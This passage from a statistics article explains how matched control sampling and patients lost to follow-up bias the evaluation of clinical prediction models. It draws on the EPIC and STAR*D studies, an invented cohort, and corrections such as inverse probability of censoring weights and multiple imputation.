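Weighting can't represent people who had no chance of selection. Matched designs routinely exclude people in this way, because investigators draw controls only from matching groups that contain cases. Suppose that 1,000 of the younger patients in the invented cohort were under 30 and none of them had the event. If the investigators matched on narrower age bands, they would select no controls under 30, and the weights would add up to 9,000 instead of 10,000.

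*On the estimation of inclusion probabilities for weighted analyses* (López-Nieto-Veitch, De Sabbata and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme example from EPIC, a large European study of diet and cancer. From 141,411 women, investigators had selected 853 with endometrial cancer and one control for each. They matched on study centre, menopausal status, age to within six months, the date and hour of the blood sample, time since the last meal and, for some women, the phase of the menstrual cycle. About 97.6% of the cohort did not have the cancer and did not match any selected case closely enough to serve as a control.

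The Kaplan–Meier-type weights added up to only 3,420, so the weighted sample represented the 3,432 eligible women. A quarter of these women had the cancer, compared with 0.6% of the full cohort, and the estimated risk was therefore far too high.

As a simple check, every team should add up the weights before rescaling them. Rentroia-Pacheco and colleagues advise multiplying the control weights by a constant so that they sum to the number of controls in the cohort. This is sensible when the total is slightly off. In EPIC, however, the constant would have been about 55, and the rescaled weights would have had the right total but still represented only women who resembled a case.

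Smoothed weights from a generalized additive model did much better, adding up to 137,504 and reproducing the full cohort's survival curve almost exactly. The smoothing lets a control represent similar women who were not eligible. This is reasonable when the women differ in the hour they gave blood, but less reasonable when a whole age group is missing.

In simulated cohorts of 100,000 people, López-Nieto-Veitch and colleagues found that smoothed weights also gave substantially biased results when two matching factors affected risk in combination but the weighting model treated them separately. Including the combination in the model removed the bias, and so did Kaplan–Meier-type weights, provided everyone had some chance of selection. No method was reliable in every setting, so they recommend comparing several. Their results cover survival curves, hazard ratios and correlations, so they don't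 show how large the error in a C-index would be.

Very large weights also cause problems. In EPIC, some smoothed weights exceeded 1,000, so a single woman's blood test could count for more than all 853 cases combined. Capping the weights at 100 halved the squared error in the estimated correlations between women's characteristics, with little added bias. Capping is riskier when the weights correct for a strong predictor. In the invented cohort, capping the weights at 20 would again leave younger patients underrepresented, and the correct model's AUC would be 0.755.

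Teams sometimes inherit a dataset without a record of how its controls were chosen. If they know the matching factors and can still count the cohort, they can rebuild the weights. If they know only the overall event rate, they have to give every control the same weight, which leads to the errors in the first table above. Losing a purely technical matching factor may matter less. In EPIC, leaving out factors such as the hour of the blood sample hardly changed the results with smoothed weights. With Kaplan–Meier-type weights, it improved the estimate of absolute risk but made the hazard ratios less accurate. The original investigators can avoid these problems by storing each patient's sampling probability with the data.

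### Whether matching saves enough to be worth it

Bansal and Pepe found that matching made estimates only modestly more precise for the same number of assays, which may not justify all this work. They simulated cohorts of 5,000 people and measured the marker in 250 cases and 500 controls, who were either chosen at random or matched to cases on quarters of the baseline predictor. With matching, the standard deviation of the estimated gain in AUC was 86% of its value with random controls.

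Bansal and Pepe got almost the same improvement without matching. They used the random controls to model how the marker varied with the baseline predictor, then applied that model to everyone in the cohort without the event. This reduced the standard deviation to 84%, and adding matching left it at 84%. The method requires an assumption about how the marker depends on the baseline predictor.

In the invented cohort, too, most of the advantage comes from using the whole cohort's ages. The correct model's AUC varies with which controls the team draws. The standard error from this source is 0.0076 with 600 random controls and 0.0041 with 600 weighted matched controls. Weighting the random controls to the cohort's known age distribution reduces it to 0.0036. For the marker alone, matching makes the specificity estimate less precise. Its standard error is 2.3 percentage points with matched controls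 and 1.7 with random ones, because younger patients make up 83% of those without the event but only 200 of the 600 matched controls.

A second set of simulations used real data on 426 patients examined for a narrowed kidney artery, 98 of whom had one. The new predictor was creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function. Matching improved some measures with one control per case but did not help with two.

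Matching also makes confidence intervals harder to calculate. Bansal and Pepe had no formula for them, and the simple bootstrap can't redraw controls from the cohort because most members have no marker measurement. They therefore simulate the missing values from a model of the marker. The intervals were accurate in their tests, but they warn that the intervals become unreliable when the marker adds almost nothing.

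Random controls from a fully listed cohort are therefore the better default when a study mainly aims to measure a model's performance. Matching is easier to defend when the investigators also want to estimate the marker's odds ratio, because its benefit for that purpose is well established. Bansal and Pepe advise simulating both designs with pilot data before choosing, since the better design depends on the measure, the number of controls and how strongly the marker is associated with the matching factors.

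## What happens when early leavers are excluded

When a team tests a model only on patients who completed the trial, the test set depends on who moved abroad, became frustrated with the clinic or became too ill to attend. Investigators don't set the chances of these events, whereas in a case-control study they choose which controls to sample, so they can calculate each person's chance of selection and correct for it.

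Excluding leavers also changes what the model predicts. At the index date, a patient wants to know the probability of having the outcome within five years, P(Y = 1 | X). Reps, Rijnbeek and colleagues (2021) point out in *An empirical analysis of dealing with patients who are lost to follow-up* that a model trained on completers predicts the probability given that the patient remains in the data. This is P(Y = 1 | X, S = 1), where S = 1 marks a completer. A doctor can't check the extra condition, because nobody knows at the index date who will stay.

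### Three patterns of leaving

The two probabilities are sometimes equal. It depends on why patients leave.

**Random dropout.** Suppose a computer fault destroys the follow-up records of a random 18% of the invented cohort. This leaves 8,200 patients, of whom 492 have the event on average, so the expected event rate is still 6.0%. Random losses like this reduce precision but don't introduce bias. Statisticians call these outcomes missing completely at random.

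Recorded predictors sometimes explain why patients leave. For example, older patients may leave more often because they find the journey to the clinic hard. If patients of the same age and marker status are equally likely to stay whether or not they will have the event, the risk among completers in each age and marker group is still correct. Excluding early leavers changes only the sizes of the groups. This is usually called "missing at random", a confusing term because leaving still depends on age.

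Dropout can be related to the outcome itself. For example, early symptoms that the study never recorded may keep some patients at home. Patients who will have the event then leave more often than others of the same age and marker status, so the risks observed among completers are too low. Statisticians call these outcomes missing not at random. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* uses the term "informative censoring" when a cohort selectively loses people at high risk.

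The guideline's example comes from HIV treatment programmes, which measured each patient's CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. In programmes that actively followed up their patients, those lost within a year had started with a median count of 115, close to the 123 of those who stayed. In programmes without active follow-up, the median was 64 for those lost and 123 for those who stayed. This second comparison rules out the possibility that patients left at random. It can't show whether the low counts fully explain who left, or whether patients with the same count also left more often when they were about to die.

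Completers' data can't answer that question in any study, because the answer depends on the outcomes that are missing.

### Same number of leavers, different bias

Two versions of the invented cohort show how much the pattern of dropout matters. In both, 10% of younger patients and 50% of older patients leave, 1,800 people in total, all before anyone could observe an event.

In version A, whether a patient leaves depends only on age. In version B, it also depends on the outcome among older patients. Of those who would have the event, 70% leave, compared with 45% of the rest. In both versions, 1,000 older patients leave (280 + 720 in version B).

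| Score of the correct model | All 10,000 patients | Completers, version A | Completers, version B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Patients analysed | 10,000 | 8,200 | 8,200 |
| Events | 600 | 380 | 300 |
| Event rate | 6.0% | 4.6% | 3.7% |
| AUC | 0.807 | 0.784 | 0.731 |
| Sensitivity at 10% | 53.3% | 42.1% | 32.0% |
| Specificity at 10% | 91.5% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| PPV at 10% | 28.6% | 28.6% | 17.9% |
| O/E ratio | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

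The AUC falls in version A because the completers include fewer older patients. Pairs with an older case and a younger non-case, which the model always ranks correctly, make up 55% of pairs in the full cohort and 47% among completers. In version B, these pairs make up 36% among completers because so many older cases left early.

Calibration and PPV are preserved in version A because the model includes age, the only factor that affects leaving. A model that uses only the marker could be perfectly calibrated in the target population and still have an O/E ratio of 0.82 among the version A completers, because the marker-positive patients who stay are younger than those who leave. Even when recorded predictors explain the leaving, therefore, the model has to use them or the analyst has to correct for them separately.

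In version B, even the correct model appears to overestimate risk by a quarter. A team might respond by recalibrating it to the completers or training a new model on them, but either would make the predictions worse. The new model would give older marker-positive patients a risk of 17.9%, against a true 28.6%, and older marker-negative patients a risk of 5.2%, against a true 9.1%. Its O/E ratio would be exactly 1 among completers, but in a clinic with all 10,000 patients, it would predict 446 events and 600 would occur.

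Comparing leavers with completers would hardly help the team tell the two versions apart. Leavers have the same ages in both. In version A, 50% of older patients leave, whether they are marker-positive or marker-negative. In version B, 52% of older marker-positive patients and 47% of older marker-negative patients leave, but a small difference like this could also arise if the marker affected leaving directly.

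Excluding leavers doesn't always lower the AUC. Suppose the age groups swap roles, so that 10% of older patients leave regardless of outcome, along with 70% of the younger patients who would have the event and 45% of the other younger patients. This removes most of the cases that are hard for the model, and its AUC among completers is 0.851. A reader who doesn't know who left and why can't assume that a completers-only score is conservative.

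### Who left a large depression trial

Many patients drop out of depression trials, and researchers often use data from these trials to train models. The largest source is STAR*D, a US trial that enrolled 4,041 outpatients with major depression at 41 clinics. Everyone first took citalopram, a common antidepressant, for up to 14 weeks. Patients who did not improve enough could try up to three further treatments. Models trained on depression trials usually predict remission, which means that symptoms have almost disappeared.

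According to *Predictors of Attrition During Initial (Citalopram) Treatment for Depression*, the trial's report on dropout, 26% of patients left the first treatment for non-medical reasons. About a third of these never returned after the baseline visit. Another 610 came back at least once but left before the 12-week visit, most of them by week 6.

Younger patients and those with less education were more likely to leave. The odds ratio for dropping out was 0.76 for each additional ten years of age. African American patients left more often, particularly after returning at least once. Patients who had had more than one episode of depression left less often. Patients with public insurance or with three or more other psychiatric conditions also tended to leave more often, but these results did not meet the report's strict threshold for significance. Baseline depression severity made little difference.

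Patients did not leave at random, since several recorded traits predicted who left. Leaving may also have been related to the outcome. Patients who returned at least once before leaving had worse symptoms at their last visit than those who stayed, although they also had fewer side effects. But their last visit usually came earlier, when the drug had had less time to work and the dose was lower. The comparison therefore can't distinguish patients who left because they were not improving from those who left before they could improve.

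Patients who left this trial usually stopped the study's treatment and were no longer observed. The missing outcome could therefore be either how a patient fared after leaving or how they would have fared had they stayed in treatment. A team has to decide which one its model should predict before it can say what is missing.

### How 67% became 35%

The treatment of leavers also affects the trial's best-known result. Its summary paper, *Acute and longer-term outcomes in depressed outpatients* (2006), reported that 67% of patients would reach remission after up to four treatments. The remission rates at the four steps were 36.8%, 30.6%, 13.7% and 13.0%, and the total comes from multiplying the chances of not reaching remission:

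1 − 0.632 × 0.694 × 0.863 × 0.870 = 0.67.

This calculation assumes that nobody drops out between steps, or that those who do would have recovered as often as those who stay. But 3,671 patients received the first step and only 123 received the fourth.

Pigott, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *What are the treatment remission, response and extent of improvement rates*, re-analysed the patient records, counting patients who left without a recorded remission as not remitted. They found a cumulative remission rate of 35.0% (1,089 of 3,110 patients). They also object that the 2006 abstract reported the 67% rate without stating the assumption behind it, which appeared only later in the paper.

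Besides counting leavers, Pigott and colleagues used the outcome that the trial's protocol specified, a depression scale that assessors scored over the telephone without knowing how far the patient's treatment had progressed. The summary paper had used a questionnaire that patients filled in at the clinic. The re-analysis also dropped 931 patients who had no qualifying score on the telephone scale at the start, including 99 whose scores already counted as remission. When clinic questionnaire scores replaced missing final scores, the cumulative rate was 41.3%.

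The published rates for each step make it possible to roughly separate these effects. In the re-analysis they were 25.5%, 21.3%, 13.2% and 10.4%. Combining them as in 2006, as if nobody had left between steps, gives a cumulative rate of 54%.

| Calculation | Cumulative remission |
|---|---:|
| 2006 step rates, assuming leavers do as well as stayers | 67% |
| 2023 step rates, same assumption | 54% |
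| 2023 count, leavers without a recorded remission not remitted | 35% |

The new scale and eligibility rules account for about 13 points of the fall, and the patients who stopped between steps account for about 19. This split does not fully separate dropout from the other changes. The 2023 step rates already count a missing final score as no remission, and many of those scores are missing because the patient left. Some of the patients who stopped between steps had improved enough to enter the trial's follow-up phase, so they had not dropped out.

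The 35% is a sound estimate of the share of patients starting this programme who will reach a recorded remission during it. Using it to estimate how many would recover if everyone stayed requires the extreme assumption that no leaver would have recovered. The 67% also relies on an assumption about leavers, chosen for convenience. The choice of assumption matters a great deal because more than half of the patients (53.7%) dropped out at some point. Analysts can at least calculate bounds on the leavers' possible outcomes.

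The original investigators stand by their results. In _The STAR*D Data Remain Strong_, Rush, Trivedi and colleagues (2023) reply that the 2006 paper was an overview, which the editor of the *American Journal of Psychiatry* invited after the main outcome papers had appeared there and in other major journals. The re-analysts continued the argument in *Psychiatric Times* (2024). Which scale the protocol specified can be determined from the trial's records, but not how the early leavers would have fared.

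### Models built on completers

*Cross-trial prediction of treatment outcome in depression* (Chekroud, Zotti and colleagues, 2016) used the trial's data to predict who would reach remission on citalopram. Of the 4,041 patients, 1,949 (48%) were completers. The model used 25 of 164 questions that patients could answer themselves, and was right for 64.6% of patients in cross-validation. In a separate trial, it was right for 59.6% of 151 patients taking a closely related drug, but did no better than chance among 140 patients taking a different combination of drugs.

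The 2,092 non-completers can't all be dropouts, since only about 1,050 patients dropped out of the first treatment. The Mental Elf's summary of the study, *Can a machine learning approach help us predict what specific treatments work*, describes the outcome as a final score after at least 12 weeks. But the trial allowed patients to switch treatments from week 4 if they could not tolerate citalopram, and after 9 weeks if they still had substantial symptoms. A 12-week requirement would therefore probably exclude many patients for whom the drug had already failed.

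The model's other scores support this. The Mental Elf reports a sensitivity of 62.8%, a specificity of 66.2% and a PPV of 64.0%, which together imply that about 49% of the completers reached remission. The summary paper reports a remission rate of 36.8% for the first treatment. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same in a group with that lower rate, the PPV would be 52%.

Accuracy would barely change, at 65%, but it would be a much smaller improvement over predicting "no remission" for everyone. That rule would be right 51% of the time among the completers, but 63% of the time at a remission rate of 36.8%. Sensitivity and specificity could also change once the other patients were included. For example, years of education was one of the model's strongest predictors of remission, and it also predicted which patients stayed in the trial.

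Other teams have chosen patients by rules that depend more directly on the outcome. *Replication of machine learning methods to predict treatment outcome with antidepressant medications* (Nunez, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) predicted which STAR*D patients would fail to reach remission with two treatments. Following an earlier study by Nie and colleagues, it kept patients who stayed at least four weeks and then either continued to the second treatment or left the first one in remission. Patients who did not continue to the second treatment were therefore included only if they were in remission.

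*Correction* (Nunez, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) replaced many of the original figures. The best corrected AUC was 0.79. The 571 patients whose depression resisted both treatments made up 26.2% of those analysed, which implies a total of about 2,180. The AUC measures how well the model ranks patients who either recover or stay in treatment, a group that a doctor can't identify in advance.

Excluding patients who left before week 2 was reasonable, because the models used measurements from that week and could not have made a prediction without them. Patients who left later belong in the test, because they were still in the trial when the models would have made their predictions.

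Smaller studies also commonly exclude early leavers. *Development of a model to predict antidepressant treatment response for depression*, a study of US veterans, analysed only the 660 of 809 patients who completed the three-month assessment. It excluded 18% of patients, the same share that left the invented cohort, where the AUC could be 0.784 or 0.731 depending on why they left.

Recent studies still select patients this way. In *Generalizability of Treatment Outcome Prediction Across Antidepressant Treatment Trials in Depression*, Zhukovsky, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) trained models on brain scans and clinical data from one trial and tested them on another. They included 138 of the 144 patients in the Canadian trial, those with at least six weeks of treatment and complete baseline data. They included 225 of the 296 patients in the American trial. Excluding six Canadian patients can't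 have changed the results much. But they excluded almost a quarter of the American patients, although some of those may have completed the trial and lacked a usable scan.

One of the American test groups consisted of 60 patients who took a placebo for eight weeks, did not respond and then switched to the drug. This added a selection step, because anyone who left during the placebo stage could not join the group. The best model from the Canadian trial that used only pretreatment data had an AUC of 0.67 in these patients, compared with 0.62 in the 110 who took the drug from the start. Persistence could have contributed to that difference, but with groups this small it could easily be chance.

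*Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies that compared antidepressants and lists incomplete reporting of how missing data were handled as a common weakness. Only one study reported calibrated probabilities, so readers of the other 18 can't tell whether the predicted chance of remission was right even for the patients who stayed in the study.

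### Four ways of handling leavers

Excluding all leavers is only one option. Some leavers have the event before they go, and a team has to decide what to do with them. Reps and colleagues compared four strategies:

- Keep every leaver, and record "no event" for those who had not had it when they left.
- Exclude every leaver.
- Exclude only the leavers who had not had the event.
- Keep every leaver and fit a survival model, which treats a patient as event-free up to the departure and unknown afterwards.

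The invented cohort illustrates the effects of the first three. The same people leave as in version A, but their departures are spread over the five years, so the team sees half of the leavers' 220 events before those people leave.

| Strategy | Events / patients | Event rate | Apparent risk, older marker positive | AUC, correct model | O/E ratio, correct model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Keep all leavers | 490 / 10,000 | 4.9% | 21.4% | 0.780 | 0.82 |
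| Exclude all leavers | 380 / 8,200 | 4.6% | 28.6% | 0.784 | 1.00 |
| Exclude only event-free leavers | 490 / 8,310 | 5.9% | 37.5% | 0.817 | 1.21 |
| Truth | 600 / 10,000 | 6.0% | 28.6% | 0.807 | 1.00 |

Excluding only the event-free leavers keeps every observed event, but every leaver who remains in the analysis is then a case. Groups with many leavers therefore appear to be at much higher risk than they are, even though the overall event rate here is almost right. The AUC is also too high, because the extra cases are mostly older patients, who are easy for the model to detect.

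Reps and colleagues describe a model trained with early leavers excluded as predicting either the event or loss to follow-up. When sicker patients leave more often, the model also learns from cases who are sicker than usual.

#### The simulation

To test the strategies against known outcomes, the researchers predicted nausea within three years for 86,360 US patients who had started drug treatment for depression. Of these patients, 60.5% had less than three full years of records. The researchers filled in the missing outcomes with a model trained on the patients with full records, and treated the result as the truth. They set aside a quarter of the patients as a test set with complete outcomes.

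In the remaining data, they made between 10% and 90% of patients leave on random dates. They chose these patients at random in one set of simulations and by highest score on the Charlson index, which summarises a patient's recorded illnesses, in the other.

When patients left at random, all four strategies ranked patients about equally well. When the sickest patients left, excluding only the event-free leavers ranked patients clearly worse. That strategy also substantially overestimated risk, and the error grew as more patients left. Keeping all leavers slightly underestimated risk, while excluding all of them gave generally good calibration. The team could not check the calibration of the survival model, a form of Cox regression, because the software did not supply the baseline risk needed to calculate probabilities.

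#### Twenty-one real outcomes

The researchers then trained models for 21 outcomes, from insomnia to stroke, in patients treated for depression. They used four strategies and horizons of one and three years for each outcome, which gave 168 models.

At one year, the strategies gave similar AUCs, except for acute liver injury, which was rare, and for ventricular arrhythmia and sudden cardiac death, which often end a patient's record. Differences were larger at three years, when more patients had left, and excluding only the event-free leavers tended to perform worst, whether the test data included all leavers or none. In further tests on liver injury and on suicidal thoughts or behaviour, with horizons of up to eight years, Cox regression ranked patients no better than logistic regression when both kept all leavers.

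#### Why they advise keeping leavers

Excluding all leavers gave the best calibration in the simulation, yet Reps and colleagues recommend keeping them in the training data, mainly because models trained without them on real outcomes ranked patients less well for sudden cardiac death and heart attacks. A fatal heart attack ends the patient's record, so excluding everyone with an incomplete record discards the fatal cases, and the model is trained to predict heart attacks that people survive. Excluding leavers can also leave too few patients to train on.

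The simulation could not have revealed this problem because it resembled version A, with departures that depended on chance or recorded illness, never on the outcome. It also filled in outcomes by giving the original leavers the same risks as completers with the same predictors, even if the leavers had actually fared worse. Excluding all leavers works well under those conditions, but in version B it would have produced a model that underestimated risk.

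The simulation also made it easier than usual to predict outcomes for the sickest patients, all of whom had left the training data. This is because penalised logistic regression had generated most of the outcomes, and the team used the same kind of model to predict them. A model that has to extrapolate to such patients will usually do worse on real outcomes.

The results for the real outcomes have a different weakness, because nobody knows what happened to the leavers afterwards. If the test set includes them, anyone who left before having an event is labelled "no event", which repeats the error in the training data and favours models trained with the same labelling rule. Part of the trouble with fatal outcomes comes from counting death as loss to follow-up. A team with records of deaths and their causes can keep the patients who died and code them correctly, whether or not it excludes people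 who changed insurer.

The recommendation to keep early leavers is reasonable for ranking patients when the event can end observation. It is weaker for estimating risk, because the predicted risks will be too low. Reps and colleagues accept this and advise recalibrating if the true event rate is known. If it isn't, a team needs methods that the study did not test, such as weighting the patients who completed follow-up or imputing the missing outcomes.

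They also advise testing every model twice, once with leavers in the test data and once without. The second test takes little extra work, and a large difference between the two scores is a useful warning. But the scores can be close and both be wrong. In the invented cohort, the two tests give AUCs of 0.780 and 0.784, both below the true value of 0.807.

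## Correcting for patients who left early

Neither keeping nor excluding patients who left early gives the true AUC, so a team has to estimate what happened to them. It can use a survival model, weight the patients who stayed, or impute the missing outcomes. Each method depends on an assumption about the patients who left, as do the simpler rules that teams often apply without realizing they are making one.

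### Rules that fill in a single value

The simplest rule counts every patient who left early as event-free. In version A of the invented cohort, where leaving depends only on age and nobody has the event before leaving, this gives an event rate of 380/10,000, or 3.8%, instead of 6.0%. The rule assigns zero risk to an older marker-positive patient who left, although 28.6% of similar patients who stayed had the event. A program applies this rule by default if it searches the records for an event and enters "no" when it finds none.

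In a stroke study, this rule assumes the best about leavers. For a model that predicts remission from depression, it assumes the worst.

When a trial measures symptoms at every visit, analysts can take another shortcut and carry a patient's last value forward. If a patient leaves in week 4 with a high depression score, the analyst enters the same score for week 12. This assumes that the patient's condition would not have changed. Some patients who left early would have recovered, but the rule counts them as failures. In a disease that gets steadily worse, such as dementia, the rule makes patients who left look too healthy. Both rules also treat a guess as an observation, so the confidence intervals are too narrow.

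### Survival models

A survival model includes each patient for as long as they were followed. Suppose a study starts with 100 patients and 10 have the event in the first year. Another 30 leave at the end of that year, and 6 of the remaining 60 have the event in the second year. The chance of going two years without the event is 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, so the two-year risk is 19%. Counting the 30 who left as event-free would give 16%, and excluding them would give 23% (16 of 70).

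This is the Kaplan–Meier calculation. Cox regression, the usual survival model, adds predictors:

risk by time t = 1 − S₀(t)^exp(βx),

where S₀(t) is the chance that a patient whose predictors are all zero is still event-free at time t, and β contains the coefficients of the predictors x. The Kaplan–Meier calculation assumes that the 30 leavers had the same risk in the second year as the 60 who stayed. Cox regression assumes this only for patients with the same predictors.

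Survival models use all of each patient's follow-up and give a risk for every horizon. Bandyopadhyay, Wolfson and colleagues (2014), in *Data mining for censored time-to-event data*, point out that Cox regression gives each predictor a linear effect unless the analyst specifies otherwise, and that standard software drops any patient with a missing predictor, which in health records can mean most patients. Newer methods such as random survival forests don't assume linear effects. But any survival model accounts for early departures only in training. The team still has to score the model's predictions on test patients whose outcomes may be unknown.

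Many teams prefer an ordinary classifier, which needs a yes-or-no outcome for each patient. *A jackknife approach to estimate the prediction uncertainty from binary classifiers* cites two earlier comparisons as evidence that classifiers rank patients poorly when they treat those who left early as missing data. Excluding these patients can also make little difference. In *Literature‐informed ensemble machine learning for three‐year diabetic kidney disease risk prediction*, 1,895 patients (10.1%) had not completed three years when the study ended, and excluding them changed the AUC by only 0.007. The paper suggests relying on survival models alone when more than 25% of patients have incomplete follow-up, but a percentage is a poor guide because it leaves out why follow-up ended. These patients' records stopped because the study ended, which has little to do with their health. Versions A and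 B of the invented cohort both lose 18% of patients, but their scores are very different.

### Weights for a fixed horizon

Inverse probability of censoring weights let a team keep its classifier. Write G(s | X) for the probability that a patient with predictors X is still under observation at time s. For a horizon t, the weights are:

- 1/G(event time | X) for a patient who had the event before t
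- 1/G(t | X) for a patient whom the team observed past t without the event
- 0 for everyone else, meaning patients who left before t without the event.

Leavers with a weight of zero still contribute, because the team uses them to estimate G.

Patients who have the event need a weight based on G at the time of the event, since the team had to observe them only until then. Suppose departures in version A are spread evenly over the five years, so G for older patients falls from 1 to 0.5. An older patient who has the event after one year had a 90% chance of still being under observation and gets a weight of 1.11. For an event after four years, the chance is 60% and the weight is 1.67. An older patient who completes the five years without the event gets a weight of 2. The team observes 300 of the 400 events among older patients, and these weights bring the total back to 400 on average, whereas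 giving all 300 a weight of 2 would produce 600.

*On the estimation of inverse-probability-of-censoring weights for the evaluation of survival prediction* explains why an analysis that drops patients who left early underestimates survival. The later a patient's event, the more likely the patient is to leave before it happens, so the remaining data contain too large a share of early events.

#### Estimating the probability of staying

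The easiest way to estimate G is to run the Kaplan–Meier calculation with leaving as the event. This gives everyone the same G. In version A, where all departures come at the start, G is 0.82, so every completer gets a weight of 1.22. The event rate stays at 4.6% and the AUC at 0.784, because weighting all completers equally can't make up for the missing older patients.

Loh and colleagues (2025, *JMIR AI*) note that the length of follow-up in health records typically depends on patients' characteristics, so the weights should depend on those characteristics too. One option is a Cox regression for the time of leaving. *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis* describes another for trials with scheduled visits, in which a logistic regression estimates each patient's probability of leaving at each visit from baseline and later measurements. The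 analyst then multiplies the probabilities of staying. A patient with a 10%, 20% and 25% chance of leaving at three successive visits has a 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 54% chance of staying through all three, which gives a weight of 1 / 0.54 = 1.85.

#### Using the weights in training and scoring

If patient i has outcome yᵢ, predicted risk pᵢ and weight wᵢ, and n is the number of patients including leavers, the weighted training loss is

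loss = (1/n) Σ wᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, pᵢ),

where ℓ is whatever penalty the classifier normally minimises. Most software accepts a weight for each patient, so the algorithm itself needs no changes. The Brier score takes the same form with the squared error as the penalty:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ wᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)².

For the AUC, each pair of a patient i with the event and a patient j without it gets the product of their weights:

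AUC = Σ wᵢwⱼ cᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢwⱼ,

where cᵢⱼ is 1 if the patient with the event has the higher predicted risk, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise.

The scores came before the training method. Graf and colleagues proposed the weighted Brier score in 1999, assuming that leaving was unrelated to the outcome or the predictors. Komiyama and Matsuda (2026) report in *Partial Identification of Survival Prediction Performance under Dependent Right Censoring* that Gerds and Schumacher proved in 2006 that the score converges on the right value, and extended it to leaving that depends on the predictors.

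Uno, Cai and colleagues (2009) made a similar correction to the C-index in *On The C-Statistics For Evaluating Overall Adequacy Of Risk Prediction Procedures*. The ordinary C-index depends partly on how long the study followed people, because that determines which pairs are usable. Uno's version weights each usable pair by 1/G(T)², where T is the time of the earlier event. G is squared because both patients had to be under observation at that time. Users should check which G their software estimates. The *UnoC* function in the R package survAUC is valid only if patients leave at random, so it would not correct for the missing older patients in version A.

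Vock and colleagues (2016) turned the weights into a general method for machine learning. *Reduction techniques for survival analysis* describes the method in three steps: estimate G from the training data, calculate the weights, and train any classifier that accepts them. *Improving five-year survival prediction via multitask learning across HPV-related cancers* adopts the method and applies the weights to both the training loss and the test scores.

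### A comparison in insurance records

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, including Vock, had already tested the idea on Bayesian networks, which describe how risk factors depend on one another. They predicted the five-year risk of a heart attack, stroke or related procedure in 172,571 members of a health plan in the American Midwest. For 71% of the members, the records were too short to show whether they had an event within five years. The team trained the networks on three quarters of the members and tested them on the rest. For half of the comparison, they used the shortcut of excluding members who left without an event while keeping those who had one.

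| Model | Mean predicted risk | C-index |
|---|---:|---:|
| Simple network, event-free leavers excluded | 5.60% | 0.837 |
| Simple network, weighted | 2.67% | 0.843 |
| Averaged network, event-free leavers excluded | 5.34% | 0.843 |
| Averaged network, weighted | 2.45% | 0.849 |
| Cox regression | 2.12% | 0.839 |

The observed risk in the test set was 2.61%. The networks trained without weights predicted about twice as many events as occurred, while the weighted ones were within 7% of the observed number. Weighting barely improved how well the networks ranked patients by risk. Vock and colleagues later compared several machine-learning methods and also found that weighting improved calibration but left discrimination about the same.

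This is convincing evidence against the shortcut, but the test was easy for the weighted models because the benchmark shares their assumption about dropout. The team gave everyone the same G, arguing that most records ended because the study ended or a member changed employer. The benchmark, an observed risk of 2.61%, is a Kaplan–Meier estimate, which also assumes that leaving is unrelated to risk. If members with failing health had left the plan more often, the predictions and the benchmark would both have been too low.

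### Multiple imputation

Multiple imputation fills in each missing outcome several times, at random, from an estimated probability. In version A, 160 of the 560 older marker-positive completers had the event. The analyst gives each of the 560 leavers in that group a 28.6% chance of the event, which adds another 160 events on average. Doing the same in the other groups brings the total to 600 events.

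The analyst repeats this to make, say, 20 completed datasets, each based on slightly different estimates of the risks, then calculates the AUC in every one and averages the results. The uncertainty of that average has two parts:

total variance = W + (1 + 1/m)B,

where W is the average variance of the score within a dataset, B is the variance of the score between datasets, and m is the number of datasets. B is large when the missing outcomes matter a lot, so the confidence interval widens as it should.

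Imputation can use everything the team recorded before a patient left. If a patient leaves a five-year study event-free after three years, only the outcome for the last two years has to be imputed, and a rising symptom score before departure can raise the imputed probability of an event. The same procedure can fill in missing predictor values.

The weakness of imputation is that the team has to model the outcome to test a model of the outcome. Suppose the model under test doubles every risk, so that its true O/E ratio is 0.5. If the team also uses it to impute outcomes for the leavers in version A, it adds 440 events to the 380 observed. The O/E ratio becomes 820/1,200, or 0.68, because the imputed outcomes match the model's predictions by construction. The imputation model should therefore be separate from the model under test.

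Weighting instead needs a model of which patients leave, so it avoids this circularity and is the better default for scoring. Imputation becomes more attractive when almost all patients of some kinds leave, because the few who stay would get very large weights. But the imputed outcomes for such patients are also based on very little data.

### The invented cohort, corrected

In version A, the weights are 1/0.9 for younger completers and 1/0.5 = 2 for older ones. The 200 older completers with the event then represent 400 patients, and the 180 younger ones represent 200, which restores the event rate of 6.0% and the AUC of 0.807. In version B, where leaving also depends on the outcome among older patients, half of the older patients still leave and the weights are the same. But only 120 older completers had the event, so they represent 240 patients instead of 400.

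| Score of the correct model | Target population, and version A after weighting | Version B after weighting |
|---|---:|---:|
| Event rate | 6.0% | 4.4% |
| AUC | 0.807 | 0.751 |
| Sensitivity at 10% | 53.3% | 43.6% |
| Specificity at 10% | 91.5% | 90.8% |
| PPV at 10% | 28.6% | 17.9% |
| O/E ratio | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Brier score | 0.049 | 0.041 |

Weighting raises the AUC in version B from 0.731 to 0.751, which closes about a quarter of the gap to the true value. It worsens the O/E ratio, from 0.80 to 0.73, because it gives more influence to older patients, whose events went missing. The Brier score is too low, which looks like better performance, only because the data contain fewer events. Letting the weights depend on the marker as well as age hardly helps. The event rate becomes 4.5% and the AUC 0.754. Imputation by age and marker gives the same event rate.

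More data at the start of follow-up could help a great deal. Suppose every patient attends a visit soon after the index date, and the older patients in version B leave because of a symptom that a nurse could record there. The symptom is present in 300 of the 400 older patients who will have the event and in 200 of the other 1,600. Of the patients with the symptom, 80% leave, compared with 40% of those without it. These figures produce exactly the departures of version B. The weights are now 1/0.2 = 5 for older completers with the symptom and 1/0.6 = 1.67 for those without it:

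| Older patients | Completers with the symptom | Completers without it | Weighted total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Event | 60 | 60 | 60 × 5 + 60 × 1.67 = 400 |
| No event | 40 | 840 | 40 × 5 + 840 × 1.67 = 1,600 |

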